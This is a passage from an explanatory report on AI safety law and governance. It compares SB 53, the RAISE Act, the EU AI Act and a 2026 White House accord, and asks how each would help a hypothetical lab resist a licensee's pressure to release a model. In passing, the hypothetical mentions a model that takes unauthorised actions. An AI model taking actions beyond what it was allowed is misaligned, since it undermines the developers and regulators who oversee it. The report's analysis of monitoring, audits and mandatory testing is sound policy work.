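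### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law makes a company's safety promises legally binding but mostly lets the company choose what to promise. Anthropic handles SB 53 in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a breach of that policy isn't automatically a breach of California law.

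The duties fall on the company that trained the model or began training it. A firm that only licenses and sells the finished model has no such duties for that model. The strictest rules apply when a developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates are companies under the same control, so a small lab could become subject to those rules as soon as a large company bought it. A minority stake without voting rights wouldn't normally have that effect.

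The law treats a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party to use, modify or copy. If Alder gave its new model to Northgate for use in office software, that would count as deployment, even if Alder sold the model to nobody else. Alder would have to publish a report on the model by the time it delivered the model. If Alder's framework also barred deployment until it had fixed the unauthorised actions, Alder could tell Northgate that delivery would be illegal. Courts are generally reluctant to make a company break the law to honour a contract.

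Alder can amend its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Northgate could reasonably argue that Alder should amend it and deliver. And if the licence made Alder liable for $50 million in damages, paying a $1 million penalty might look cheaper.

SB 53 helps a subsidiary less. A parent company that takes a model from its own lab may not count as a third party, so the rules on deployment might not apply until the parent offers the model to customers. By then the parent controls the release decision, and it can also rewrite the safety framework.

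The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have given Alder a much better answer to Northgate, because Alder couldn't have amended a state law. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

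The European Union comes closest to requiring a halt. Its AI Act puts the main duties for a general-purpose model on the provider, usually the company that developed it. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take further measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

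Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that supplies a model to another business in the EU has placed it on the market, so a private delivery to Northgate's European arm would count as a release. A licensee that heavily retrains the model can become the provider of the modified version, with its own duties. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which is enough to matter to a parent company.

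Alder would still judge for itself whether the risk was acceptable. A manager under pressure from Northgate could judge too leniently, and the Commission would have to prove later that the judgement was wrong. The act also might not apply to a delivery outside the EU. Even so, Europe's law gives a dependent lab the best reason of the three to refuse, because it covers the danger itself as well as the lab's paperwork.

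### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord on the safety of advanced AI. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again, and put a board committee in charge of the results.

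Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia also signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell other labs' models, did not, so they made no promise under the accord about how they would handle those models.

For Google DeepMind, the most useful clause may be the one requiring an independent board committee to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Google's committee would presumably belong to Alphabet's board. If the staff who test Gemini could report to it directly, they could bypass the managers responsible for launching the model. That would matter more because Google has moved its responsibility team into the department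 that handles lobbying.

The committee must also ensure that the company fixes any problems it finds, but the accord doesn't require the company to fix them before a launch. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. A company can choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. An owner who effectively controls the board, as Musk and Zuckerberg do, can also choose directors who are independent in name but unlikely to defy the owner.

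### Evaluators inside the labs

In September Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever others did. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators by late November, and that the White House accord advocated similar steps. That is a generous reading of the accord, because an auditor who checks whether controls work may see far less than someone who works among the staff.

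Evaluators of this kind can't forbid a release, but they could warn of dangers before a launch, unlike the British institute that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They might also see pressure that outsiders never hear about. If Northgate's executives rang Alder every day to demand a launch, an evaluator working inside Alder would probably find out. Whether the public found out too would depend on the evaluator's contract. For example, Anthropic lets the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports criticise its conduct in public but not disclose confidential information, which would usually include the terms of a partnership.

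Amodei goes further in his November essay and outlines a law. Besides risk assessments and embedded evaluators, he wants limits on how fast AI may improve itself and "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license", as KTVU quotes him. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and that the standards it hopes others will copy are "woefully inadequate".

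Mandatory testing would help a dependent lab more than any of the voluntary schemes, provided that a failed test blocked the launch. Alder couldn't waive the result to please Northgate, and it would lose fewer customers by waiting because its competitors would have to pass as well. A law would also need to cover licensees, because otherwise Northgate could still release a copy it already had.
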